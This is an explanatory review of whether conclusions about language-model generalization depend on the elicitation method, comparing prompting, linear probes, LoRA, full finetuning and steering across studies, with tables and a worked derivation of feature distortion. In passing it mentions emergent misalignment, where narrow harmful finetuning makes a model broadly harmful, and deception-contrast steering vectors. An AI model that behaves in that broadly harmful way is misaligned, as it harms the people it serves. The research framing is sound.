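# Whether findings about how language models generalize depend on the elicitation method

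## What elicitation methods are and what it means for a finding to depend on one

An elicitation method is a way of getting a pretrained language model to show what it can do or what it represents. Researchers use several, and two of them can lead to opposite conclusions about the same piece of information. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". After training, the model could not name the director of that work, but a model that has the sentence in its prompt can easily answer the same question.

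The claim that language models do or don't generalize from a relation to its reverse is incomplete without an account of how the model was given the relation. Other claims about generalization may be incomplete in the same way, and the only way to find out is to try more than one method on the same model.

Developers build a language model mainly by pretraining. An optimization program runs through a very large body of text and, at every position, slightly adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability it gives to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. The weights are the numbers in the model's matrices, and GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Activations are vectors that the model computes afresh for each input, layer by layer, commonly with a few thousand numbers per token at each layer.

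Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, classify methods for adapting a trained model by what they change. Prompting changes the input, finetuning changes the weights, and steering changes the activations. A probe reads the model's activations without changing any of these.

| Method | What changes | What stays fixed | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
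| Prompting | the input text | all weights | generated text, or the probabilities of candidate answers |
| Linear probe | a small classifier outside the model | all weights and the input | the classifier's score |
| LoRA | a low-rank correction beside chosen weight matrices | the original weights | as for prompting, or a new classification layer |
| Full finetuning | every weight | the architecture | as for LoRA |
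| Steering | activations, while the model runs | all weights and the input | as for prompting |

### How each method works

A prompt can contain only a question (zero-shot prompting) or put examples or facts before it. The second practice is called in-context learning, although the model's weights don't change. Researchers also have to choose how to read the answer. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) took the most probable option on multiple-choice science questions, but on arithmetic word problems they let the model write up to 300 tokens of reasoning and checked the final answer. Prompting needs no training, but Ostermann and colleagues list sensitivity to phrasing and to the order of the examples among its known weaknesses.

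The linear probe goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. The experimenter runs labelled texts through the model, stores an activation vector h for each (often the one at the last token), and fits a vector w of the same length so that the score

w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

comes out high for the right label and low for the wrong one. For multiple-choice questions, Hase and colleagues joined the question to each option in turn, computed one h per option and took the option with the highest score. The model itself never has to produce an answer, which is the attraction of the method and also its main difficulty. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that a probe can succeed on information that the model never uses for its own predictions. A sufficiently flexible probe can also memorize its training labels.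 One check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much of its accuracy survives; linear probes tend to do better on this check than non-linear ones, which is one reason for preferring them.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the commonest form of parameter-efficient finetuning, the family of methods that train a small number of weights and leave the rest alone. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, keep a pretrained matrix W fixed and train a correction beside it:

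W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is small and α is a constant that sets the size of the correction. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained model. A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, B and A have 4096 × 16 = 65,536 entries each, so LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, or one for every 128 in the original matrix. But the correction can act along at most 16 independent directions.

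The name "LoRA" covers a range of settings, even at the same rank. Hase and colleagues used rank 16 with α = 32, for a multiplier of 2 by the formula above. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, also used rank 16, but they set α to 64 and divided by the square root of r, for a multiplier of 16.

Full finetuning drops the restriction. Write θ for all the weights together and L(θ) for the loss, here the sum of −log p(correct token) over the training answers. Each step then computes

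θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where ∇L is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is the learning rate, the size of the step. (Optimizers in actual use rescale the gradient, but the idea is this one.) LoRA descends on the same loss with the same kind of step, except that only A and B can move. The two can reach equal scores by changing the weights in different ways, so equal scores on one test don't guarantee equal behaviour on another.

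Steering adds a vector while the model is running:

h ← h + c·v

In the simplest version, which Ostermann and colleagues call difference-based, the experimenter collects activations on two contrasting sets of texts, say truthful and deceptive ones, and uses the difference between the two averages as v. The number c sets the strength. This version uses no gradient descent, though others learn v by optimization. Removing the vector restores the original model.

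### Generalization and the kinds of shift

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) defines good generalization, roughly, as successfully carrying knowledge and strategies over from past experience to new experience. It is hard to decide what counts as new. For decades, researchers shuffled one dataset and split it into training and test data, so both came from the same distribution, which makes the test in-distribution. In an out-of-distribution test, the training and test data differ in some way that the experimenter can state.

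The difference can lie in the inputs or in the rule for answering them. If x is an input and y is its correct answer, the joint distribution factors as p(x, y) = p(x)p(y|x). If p(x) changes and p(y|x) does not, the inputs are unfamiliar but the rule is the same, which Hupkes and colleagues call covariate shift. If p(y|x) changes, the same input has a different correct answer, so a model that learned the old rule perfectly will be wrong.

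Comparisons of elicitation methods mostly involve four shifts. The first is a new domain, meaning texts from another source or on another subject. Alderete and colleagues, for example, trained classifiers to spot unsafe prompts in one collection and tested them on three others. The second is harder questions, though the subject may stay the same. Hase and colleagues gave a model third-grade science questions to learn from and college questions to answer. The third is a reversed relation, which keeps the fact but swaps the direction of the question, as in the Daphne Barrington example. The fourth is unrelated topics, where experimenters check whether a habit from one narrow field appears elsewhere. The main case is emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after a model is given narrow harmful examples. Generalization is the bad outcome in this fourth shift, while experimenters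 hope for it in the other three.

A question that is new relative to the finetuning data may not be new relative to the pretraining data. Hase and colleagues say they could not rule out that their test questions were in their models' pretraining data. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, avoided this problem by writing facts about made-up things ("femp are more dangerous than glon"). Prior exposure matters when comparing methods because it may not help a prompted model and a finetuned one equally.

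### The share of the gap recovered

Raw accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what a model scores with no help and what it could score with the best help available. Many studies therefore report

share of the gap recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For Hase and colleagues, the score is a model's accuracy on hard questions after training on easy ones. The floor is the same model's zero-shot accuracy, and the ceiling is its accuracy after training on hard questions. A share of 100% means that training on easy questions worked as well as training on hard ones, and 0% means that it worked no better than zero-shot prompting.

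The measure is useful within one method but can mislead when comparing two. Suppose one method has a floor of 50, a ceiling of 60 and a score of 58. It recovers 8 points out of 10, or 80%. Another has a floor of 50, a ceiling of 80 and a score of 68, so it recovers 18 points out of 30, or 60%. The second method recovers a smaller share of its gap but answers ten more questions in every hundred correctly. A reader who sees only the percentages will probably misjudge which method scores higher. The measure is also noisy when the gap is small. With 10 points between floor and ceiling, an error of 2 points in the score changes the share by 20 percentage points.

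Studies also disagree about what the floor is. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, train a strong model on labels from a weaker model and ask how far it surpasses its teacher, so their floor is the weak model's score. Hase and colleagues use the strong model's zero-shot score instead, because in their experiments the untrained strong model often scored far higher than the trained weak one. The choice can change the sign of the result. If the weak teacher scores 60, the ceiling is 80, and the strong model scores 70 zero-shot but 68 after training on the weak labels, the strong model recovers 40% of the gap by the formula of Burns and colleagues and −20% by that of Hase and colleagues.

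### When two methods disagree

A finding about generalization is usually a comparison, such as that training on one dataset works better than training on another, or that accuracy on new questions exceeds chance. If the comparison is repeated with a second elicitation method, the effect may stay about the same size, keep its direction but change in size (an advantage of 12 points may shrink to 4, for example), or reverse, so that what helped with one method hurts with the other. The finding is method-dependent in the strict sense only if the effect reverses. An effect that is clear with one method and absent with another is a borderline case. It changes the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a model can use a fact in reverse, but if the claim was about which of two things is better, it only means that the gap has shrunk to zero.

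Testing whether a finding depends on the elicitation method requires a matched comparison, with the same model, data and test, and with each method properly tuned. Comparing two separately published papers is not enough, because they will differ in many other respects. Matched comparisons are rare given how much work there is on the subject. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, objected that earlier comparisons of the two methods had used models of different sizes. Three years later, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, still attributed the mixed results in this literature to uneven set-ups. Some of the studies they reviewed had given finetuning more examples or a different model, while others had favoured prompting by finetuning for only one pass over the data.

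Scoring is a subtler problem. Ghosh and colleagues note that the usual measure, the loss on a test string, isn't comparable between finetuning and in-context learning, because the first uses new weights and a short input while the second uses the old weights and a long input. They instead test how well each version of the model tells valid strings from slightly corrupted ones, which gives a comparable classification score. Even they equalize only the data and the effort spent on tuning. Compute is harder to equalize because finetuning requires extra compute once, during training, while a long prompt requires it for every question.

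An example from reinforcement learning shows that a result can depend heavily on the readout alone. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026), an agent playing procedurally generated video games scored 5.1 times chance on unfamiliar levels when it sampled its moves from its own probabilities. The same agent scored below chance when it always took the most probable move. Language models offer the same choice between sampling and taking the top answer, so two studies can reach different conclusions about a model even without any difference in training.

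Tuning is the most common reason a finding depends on the elicitation method, and Alderete and colleagues demonstrate this most clearly. They trained a 400-million-parameter model to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, once with LoRA and once with full finetuning, using the same 29,095 prompts and 15 random seeds for each method. Before any run, they decided to count a difference as negligible if its whole 90% confidence interval lay within 2 points of zero. Both methods used conventional learning rates, which are ten times higher for LoRA. Full finetuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%, a difference of 2.06 points with an interval from 1.17 to 2.95. Many papers would treat this as a small but real advantage for full finetuning.

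Then they searched six learning rates for each method on separate validation data. LoRA scored 3.4 points lower at its conventional rate than at its best rate, while the difference for full finetuning was 0.2 points. With both at their best rates and everything else unchanged, LoRA scored 84.4% and full finetuning 84.1%, and the interval (−0.75 to 0.00) fell well inside the margin. The original gap was therefore due to the learning rate. The result covers one small model and test prompts from the same source as the training prompts, and the team did not retune the second architecture in their study, where full finetuning had led by a little under 3 points. Still, a gap of 2 or 3 points between finetuning methods is weak evidence that one is better until both have had the same learning-rate search.

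*Learning Rate Matters* (2026) found a similar result for proposed improvements on LoRA. On a one-billion-parameter model, ten versions of the method all peaked at about 37% on commonsense questions once each had a suitable learning rate. One version needed a rate more than ten times lower than plain LoRA's, so a study that used the same rate for every version would have found a large difference and attributed it to the wrong cause.

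Alderete and colleagues also compare a small, fully finetuned model with a prompted model of 8 billion parameters. The finetuned model scored higher on the original test (84.6% against 76.8%), but the prompted model scored higher on adversarial jailbreak prompts (77.7% against 69.6%). The prompted model is about twenty times larger and had different pretraining. Either difference could produce the reversal, so these results don't show that finetuning is better in distribution and prompting is better outside it. They therefore treat the prompted model as a reference point. The small model scored at chance without any training, so it could not provide a useful prompted baseline.

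### What a result from one method leaves open

Abstracts tend to state findings such as "models generalize from X to Y" without naming the elicitation method, and sometimes the terminology also obscures it. Hase and colleagues use "finetuning" for in-context learning, linear probes and a memory-saving form of LoRA. They say so in a footnote, but a reader who misses it may mistake a result from a prompt with ten examples for a result about changed weights. The harm is limited in their case because they ran all three methods and reported each, whereas most studies run only one.

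Why the method matters depends on how the reader will use the finding. A company that plans to teach a model its product catalogue by finetuning should not rely on tests that put the catalogue in the prompt. Researchers who study how to supervise strong models need to know what causes a shortfall. Burns and colleagues found that plain finetuning of a strong model on a weak model's labels typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two on language tasks. A result from finetuning alone can't show whether the missing half reflects a limit on what the strong model can do with such labels or a limit of finetuning. In the first case, no other method will recover it. In the second, a probe or a prompt with the same labels might recover more.

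## Linear probing and full finetuning under distribution shift

Full finetuning can change a model's features, while a linear probe uses them as they are. Finetuning is usually more accurate on test data that resemble the training data, but Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) found in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that it can be less accurate on data that differ. Starting from the same pretrained image networks, full finetuning scored about 2 points higher than a linear probe in distribution and about 7 points lower out of distribution. When a finetuned model fails to generalize, finetuning may therefore have caused the failure, and a probe on the same pretrained model can succeed.

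The experiments used images, and the result may not carry over to language models, partly because a language model usually has an output layer that already suits the task.

### Ten shifted image tests

An image classifier has two parts. The feature extractor turns an image into a vector of activations, and the head, a final linear layer, turns that vector into a score for each class. A pretrained network normally has no head for the experimenter's classes, so the experimenter adds one with random weights. Linear probing trains only the head, while full finetuning trains both the head and the extractor.

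Kumar and colleagues trained on six datasets and tested on ten shifted ones. The accuracies below are percentages.

| Training images | Shifted test images | Full finetuning | Linear probe | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL, the same classes from another source | 82.4 | 85.1 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, collected almost identically | 92.3 | 82.7 | −9.6 |
| Entity-30 | new subtypes of 30 kinds of thing | 60.7 | 63.2 | 2.5 |
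| Living-17 | new subtypes of 17 kinds of animal | 77.8 | 82.2 | 4.4 |
| DomainNet sketches | photographs, paintings and clip art | 55.5 | 79.7 | 24.2 |
| Satellite images of North America | Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 4.6 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2, collected almost identically | 71.5 | 69.7 | −1.8 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R, artistic renditions | 52.4 | 70.6 | 18.2 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5 | 46.4 | 5.9 |
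| ImageNet | ImageNet-A, photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong | 27.8 | 45.7 | 17.9 |
| Average | | 59.3 | 66.2 | 6.9 |

In distribution, full finetuning averaged 85.1% and the probe 82.9%.

The comparison is matched by most standards. On the smaller datasets, the team tried six learning rates for finetuning, tuned the strength of the probe's regularization (a penalty on large weights), and averaged three runs. They chose all settings on in-distribution validation data, as a practitioner would have to. When they instead chose each method's settings on the shifted data, finetuning averaged 61.3% and the probe 67.1%, so bad stopping points explain only a little of the gap. This change did put finetuning ahead on one dataset, the satellite images, by 40.2% to 37.1%.

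The probe's average lead is a poor guide to any single dataset, though. Its leads on the ten tests add up to 69 points, of which 60 come from DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, and the median lead is 4.5 points. The probe's lead is largest on DomainNet, but it also beat finetuning in distribution there, by 89.4% to 84.5%, so the ranking didn't reverse under shift. Kumar and colleagues suggest that DomainNet's training set of around 20,000 images may have been too small for finetuning.

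They also combined the two methods by training a probe first, then finetuning the whole network with that probe as its initial head. The combination averaged 85.7% accuracy in distribution, about 1 point above ordinary full finetuning, and 68.9% out of distribution, about 10 points above. It doesn't always beat the probe alone on shifted data. For example, with a large vision transformer pretrained on captioned images, the probe scored 87.6% on the shifted Living-17 images, the combination 86.1% and full finetuning 81.5%.

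### How finetuning distorts features

The proposed explanation is feature distortion: finetuning changes the features for inputs like the training data and leaves them largely alone elsewhere, and the head then suits only the changed ones. Kumar and colleagues derive this from a simplified network

f(x) = v·(Bx)

where x is an input with d numbers, B is a k by d matrix that produces k features, and v is the head. Let e = f(x) − y be the error on one training example. For the squared loss e², the gradients are

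∇_v = 2e·Bx  and  ∇_B = 2e·v xᵀ

The second gradient contains xᵀ, so training changes the features only along input directions that the training inputs span. If a direction u is perpendicular to every training input x, then xᵀu = 0, and no training step changes Bu, the features that the network computes for u.

The two gradients are also coupled, because the size of the change in B depends on v and vice versa. A random head makes large errors at first, and gradient descent reduces them by changing B and v together. The head therefore ends up fitted to the changed features. The part of an input that lies along u still produces the old features, which the head no longer maps to the right output.

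A model with two inputs and one feature is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the model computes v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), the true function is x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has found the perfect feature weights, b = (1, 1). The training inputs vary only in x₁, with x₂ fixed at zero.

Linear probing keeps b fixed and fits v so that v·1·x₁ = x₁. This gives v = 1, which is also correct for x₂, even though x₂ never varied in the training data.

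Full finetuning starts from v = 0. If the training inputs have an average square of 1, the loss is (vb₁ − 1)². With e = vb₁ − 1 and very small steps, the parameters move as

dv/dt = −2e·b₁,  db₁/dt = −2e·v,  db₂/dt = 0

Multiplying the first equation by v and the second by b₁ gives the same right-hand side, so v² and b₁² grow at the same rate and their difference never changes. It starts at 0² − 1² = −1. Training stops when vb₁ = 1, and substituting b₁ = 1/v into v² − b₁² = −1 gives

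v⁴ + v² − 1 = 0

so v² = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618, v ≈ 0.786 and b₁ ≈ 1.272. The product is 1, which means that the model is perfect on its training data. But b₂ is still 1, so the coefficient on x₂ is 0.786 instead of 1. For the input (1, 1) the model gives 1.786, and the truth is 2.

Stopping early would leave a larger error, because the coefficient on x₂ equals v throughout training, and v climbs from 0 to 0.786 without reaching 1. A better starting head does help. Starting from v = 0.5 gives a final coefficient of about 0.83, while starting from v = 2 gives about 1.82, which is too high. The argument for probing first is that it sets v = 1, where the error e is zero from the start, so finetuning changes nothing and the model stays correct everywhere.

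The general theorem is a lower bound on the error L_ood that finetuning makes on shifted data, and it holds at every moment of training:

√L_ood ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε ]

Here σ measures how far the shifted inputs extend in their narrowest direction, cos θ measures how far the pretrained features draw on directions outside the training data, w is the true linear rule, φ is the initial misalignment of the head, and ε bounds the distance of the pretrained features from ideal ones. If the head starts out perfectly aligned, φ is zero and the bound is vacuous. The bound is also vacuous if ε is larger than the first term in the brackets, so the theorem establishes nothing about bad features.

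The assumptions are strong. The network is linear with two layers, and it is trained on squared error with infinitely small steps. The training inputs span fewer than d − k directions, and both the shifted data and the pretrained features lie partly outside that span. (The example above has d − k = 1 and one training direction, so it narrowly fails the condition on the number of directions, but the proof uses the same conserved quantity.) If ideal features also exist for both distributions, the ratio of the probe's out-of-distribution error to finetuning's goes to zero as ε does. In distribution, finetuning has the lower error whenever the features are imperfect, because only finetuning can correct them.

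### Evidence for the mechanism in real networks

Kumar and colleagues tested the linear model's prediction on real networks, which are deep and nonlinear, by measuring how far each image's features moved during training. On Living-17, they moved by 0.0188 on average for in-distribution images and 0.0167 for shifted ones. The difference is in the predicted direction but is only about 13%, whereas in the linear model the features in unseen directions don't move at all. On the satellite images, the shifted features moved further than the in-distribution ones. *Lipsum-FT* (2024) reports a similar problem with CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned images. Its features changed about as much on shifted data as on data like the training set, and on DomainNet they changed more on the shifted data. The choice of starting head still considerably affected accuracy in those experiments.

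There is better evidence that restraining the features helps. On Living-17, probing first cut feature movement by a factor of nearly 20 and scored 82.6% on the shifted images, compared with 77.7% for full finetuning. Two other restraints gave smaller gains over full finetuning. A tenfold higher learning rate for the head reached 80.4%, and a penalty for leaving the pretrained weights reached 80.0%. So some kind of distortion probably does reduce accuracy in these image networks, even if the neat division between directions that move and directions that don't is mostly a property of the linear model.

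### When the probe should lose

The theory allows three exceptions, which Kumar and colleagues tested. If the pretrained features are poor, finetuning can improve them more than it damages them. With an older pretrained network that was 10 points less accurate on ImageNet, finetuning beat the probe on Living-17 both in distribution (96% to 92%) and on the shifted images (71% to 66%). If the shift is small, the new inputs lie mostly in directions that the training data cover, and finetuning keeps its usual advantage. The two tests in the table where the probe loses, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, were built to closely resemble the training data. The third exception is when the head starts out well aligned, for example because it was already trained as a probe.

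The first condition is hard to apply because nobody measures ε in a real network. The probe's in-distribution deficit doesn't work as a substitute, even though good features should leave finetuning little to repair. On the satellite images, the probe trailed full finetuning by 7.4 points in distribution but led by 4.6 on shifted data. With the poor Living-17 features, it trailed by only 4 points in distribution and by 5 on shifted data. Calling features "good" is therefore partly a judgment made after seeing the result.

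Kumar and colleagues expected the probe's advantage to grow as pretraining improved. Language models since 2022 should favour the probe, given how much pretraining they receive. But their usual form of finetuning also meets the third exception, because it doesn't involve a random head. The model answers with a token, and its pretrained output layer already assigns a score to every token. The theory implies that distortion is mainly a danger when experimenters replace the output layer with a new classifier.

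### Language models with a new head

In *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, Tomihari and Sato (2024) made the replacement in RoBERTa-base, a small language model that reads a whole text at once. They trained it on 3,000 Amazon reviews to classify sentiment into three grades and tested it on three other collections. The last column gives the average distance the features moved on Amazon reviews.

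| Method | Amazon | Dynasent | SemEval | SST-5 | Feature movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 83.0 | 42.7 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 0 |
| Full finetuning | 88.7 | 44.3 | 52.2 | 72.5 | 19.4 |
| LoRA | 86.1 | 46.7 | 55.3 | 72.9 | 11.6 |
| Probe, then full finetuning | 88.9 | 45.4 | 52.0 | 73.8 | 2.3 |
| Probe, then LoRA | 88.2 | 43.4 | 48.8 | 72.3 | 2.2 |

Full finetuning beats the linear probe on all three shifted tests, by nearly 16 points on SST-5, so the ordering from the image experiments does not hold here. Training the probe before finetuning the full model helps on two of the tests, but by about 1 point each, and the results of full finetuning varied by 1 to 2 points from run to run.

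The last column is stronger evidence against the explanation than the accuracies are. Probing first reduced feature movement more than eightfold, yet accuracy on shifted data hardly changed. LoRA moved the features five times as far as the probe-first sequence did and scored higher on two of the three tests. How close the features stay to where they began therefore doesn't determine accuracy here.

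Tomihari and Sato give another reason why features change little when probing comes first. Training a probe made the head's weights more than a hundred times larger. In their approximation, the change in the features is proportional to the head's size, and the resulting change in the output is proportional to the square of the head's size. Training can therefore fit the labels with very small feature changes when the head is large. When they rescaled the head directly, larger heads generally led to smaller feature changes. Small feature changes are therefore partly due to the head's size, and don't necessarily mean that the head started out pointing in the right direction.

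RoBERTa's features may not have been good enough for the theory to apply. On a two-way test of whether one sentence follows from another, the probe scored 57.7% and full finetuning 74.7%, so the frozen features held little that a linear classifier could use. But this defence of the theory depends on whether the features are good enough, which nobody can check beforehand.

Finetuning also beat training only a head on frozen features in a newer and larger model. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) trained reward models from gemma-2B-it, which has about 2 billion parameters. Reward models predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and normally have a new random head. In distribution, the frozen version scored 63.8% and the finetuned version 72.1%. On two shifted collections of preferences, the frozen version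 scored 66.4% and 69.5%, and the finetuned version 73.4% and 71.2%. The frozen version scored lower on all three even though its head was nonlinear and so more flexible than a linear probe.

Still, the finetuned model's lead shrank from 8.3 points in distribution to 7.0 and 1.7 on the shifted sets, as would happen if finetuning distorted the features. To preserve the features, Yang and colleagues then kept the original output layer beside the new head and continued training it to generate text. Accuracy rose by 1.1 points in distribution and by 6.4 and 2.2 on the shifted sets. This is decent evidence for a weaker form of the theory, in which finetuning a language model damages something useful but gains more than it loses. It isn't conclusive, because averaging three ordinary reward models also raised the shifted scores, by 3.4 and 2.5 points, without protecting the features.

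### Language models with their own output layer

"Probing" can mean training only the pretrained output layer. In *Large Decision Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5 models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters questions with lettered options and compared the models' scores for the letters. Without any further training, the models reached 76% to 97% of their accuracy after LoRA. Training only the output weights for the letters, with everything else frozen, recovered almost none of the remaining gain. This task is harder for a frozen model than ordinary probing, which uses a fixed set of classes, because "A" means something different in every question. Still, training only the readout again did worse than a method that changes the features.

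The results on unfamiliar tasks look more like those of the image experiments. At 27 billion parameters, LoRA training on 20,000 records from public datasets raised accuracy from 79.3% to 81.8% on human-labelled tasks from sources outside the training data. On two sets of newly written decision rules, accuracy fell from 89.1% to 88.1% on one set and stayed at 87.5% on the other. Training helped with familiar kinds of task but not new ones, though it didn't cause losses as large as those on DomainNet. Either a well-aligned head or the low rank of LoRA's correction could explain why the losses were small, and the experiment can't separate the two.

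Finetuning can harm a model's features even when it starts with a good head. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compares supervised finetuning of language models with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful answers. Supervised finetuning quickly introduced highly specialized features and often reduced the model's general capabilities, while reinforcement learning largely preserved the original representations. This sort of supervised finetuning normally keeps the pretrained output layer, so a random head can't be the only cause of the damage.

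Freezing the features also doesn't guarantee that a probe will transfer. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes on language-model activations graded the proficiency of learners' essays from the collection they were trained on, but failed on essays from other collections. Training a probe doesn't distort the features, but the probe can still rely on a direction that happens to work only in its training data. Kumar's theorem rules this out by assuming that one set of good features works for both distributions.

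Few studies directly compare probes with full finetuning in recent large models. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (2026) includes both methods and LoRA, but it studies ordered relations rather than a change of domain. There is better evidence on the related question of whether the two methods agree about which knowledge generalizes. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) took 70 relations that pretrained models already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary word, so that Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They finetuned all the weights of eleven language models on some of the subjects (Paris goes with crab) and tested them on others (what goes with Munich?), without ever mentioning continents.

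Before finetuning, they also measured how well a linear probe could decode the original relation from the model's activations. Across the 70 relations, the probe's accuracy predicted the finetuned model's accuracy on new subjects with a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the model. The correlation remained between 0.70 and 0.82 after they controlled for how well the model could recall the relation when prompted, how many answers and training subjects the relation had, and how common the subjects were in pretraining text. The finetuned models' mistakes also tended to match the probe's top answers.

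The new subjects came from the same relations as the training subjects, so this shift is milder than one from sketches to photographs. But ranking the relations by how well they generalize would produce much the same order with a probe as with full finetuning. In the image experiments, the two methods differed in their accuracy on shifted data, and researchers can misjudge that accuracy for one method while still ranking their datasets or relations correctly.

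## Prompting and finetuning on the same few examples

Prompting changes no weights, so it can't damage a model's features as finetuning can. Two studies from 2022 reported that prompted models also generalize better than finetuned ones and are less easily misled by superficial cues, but the studies mostly compared very large prompted models with small finetuned ones. When later researchers used the same model and the same examples for both methods, most of prompting's advantage disappeared, and at some model sizes finetuning did better.

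### Misleading cues

Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. A model can do well on MNLI, the usual training set, by answering "yes" whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a test called HANS to detect models that use this shortcut. For one of its pairs, "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", the shortcut gives "yes" when the right answer is "no".

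MNLI contains little evidence against the shortcut. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support it and 261 that contradict it, and a separate rule about negation could account for 133 of the 261. The shortcut gives the right answer on half of HANS, so a model that always follows it scores 50%, the same as guessing.

PAWS is a similar test, in which a model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. In its training set, QQP, very few pairs with different meanings share most of their words, according to *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020). PAWS contains many such pairs, such as "Can a dog outrun a cat?" and "Can a cat outrun a dog?"

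### Large prompted models against small finetuned ones

*Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (Si, Gan and colleagues, 2022) compares GPT-3, given 16 training examples in its prompt, with two much smaller models finetuned on the full training sets. The accuracies below are percentages.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 340 million parameters, finetuned | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
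| RoBERTa, 354 million parameters, finetuned | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |
| GPT-3, prompted | 77.6 | 75.3 | 83.5 | 73.7 |

GPT-3 loses much less accuracy on the challenge sets, and Si and colleagues conclude that prompting it is more robust than finetuning smaller models. But RoBERTa is still more accurate on HANS, and GPT-3's drop there is small partly because it is less accurate on MNLI to begin with.

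On PAWS, GPT-3 leads by more than 33 points. The finetuned models score well below 50%, so the shortcut must be leading them to wrong answers. But Mosbach and colleagues report that always giving the more common answer scores 71.8% on their version of PAWS. If the answers in Si's version are similarly balanced, GPT-3 avoids the shortcut without showing much ability to do the task.

The comparison changes three things at once. GPT-3 is about 500 times larger than RoBERTa, was pretrained differently, and is given 16 examples, while the finetuned models get a whole training set. The last difference matters because models learn the shortcut from the training set, and 16 examples may contain too little evidence for it.

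GPT-3 may not learn much from its 16 examples. It scored 77.2 on reading-comprehension questions from new domains, whether the examples in its prompt came from those domains or the old ones. Si and colleagues suggest that examples in a prompt mainly specify the task. A model that uses them only for this purpose won't pick up their misleading patterns or learn much else from them.

The other study is broader. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, tested over 350 models on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and on 15 other question sets. They measured

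effective robustness = out-of-distribution score − score expected from the in-distribution score

where the expected score comes from a trend fitted to fully finetuned models. Prompted models lay well above the trend. This means that they did better on new questions than finetuned models with the same SQuAD score, which is a different claim from doing better on new questions overall. The best finetuned model did about as well out of distribution as the best prompted one, and over 10 points better on SQuAD.

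Model size again complicates the comparison, because the prompted models went up to 175 billion parameters while, as Mosbach and colleagues note, the finetuned ones stopped at about 1.5 billion. Awadalla and colleagues saw little effect of size among fully finetuned BERT and GPT-2 models. But when they finetuned on only a few examples, the two GPT models with over a billion parameters were more robust than the smaller models, which they say could be due to either size or architecture. Effective robustness fell as they increased the number of finetuning examples from 16 to 1,024.

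Models that Awadalla's team finetuned to generate an answer were more robust than models given a new output layer for marking the answer in the text. This fits the theory that a randomly initialized output layer encourages feature distortion, so some of the apparent effect of finetuning may have come from the new layer.

### The same model with the same sixteen examples

Mosbach and colleagues removed most of these differences. They used seven OPT models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same data. Each method used 16 examples from MNLI, QQP or RTE (a smaller inference dataset), and they repeated the experiment with ten random draws of examples. The finetuned models kept their pretrained output layer and answered "Yes" or "No", as the prompted models did. For models trained on MNLI or RTE, the out-of-distribution test was the part of HANS that targets word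 overlap.

The table below gives the finetuned model's average HANS accuracy minus the prompted model's, in percentage points, with examples from RTE.

| | Finetuned 125M | Finetuned 1.3B | Finetuned 6.7B | Finetuned 13B | Finetuned 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted 6.7B | 0 | 2 | 12 | 14 | 9 |
| Prompted 13B | −4 | −1 | 9 | 11 | 5 |
| Prompted 30B | −11 | −8 | 2 | 3 | −2 |

The published caption doesn't make clear which score is subtracted from which. A negative number must mean that prompting did better, because the prompted 30-billion-parameter model averages 60.5% on HANS and the smallest finetuned models score about 50%.

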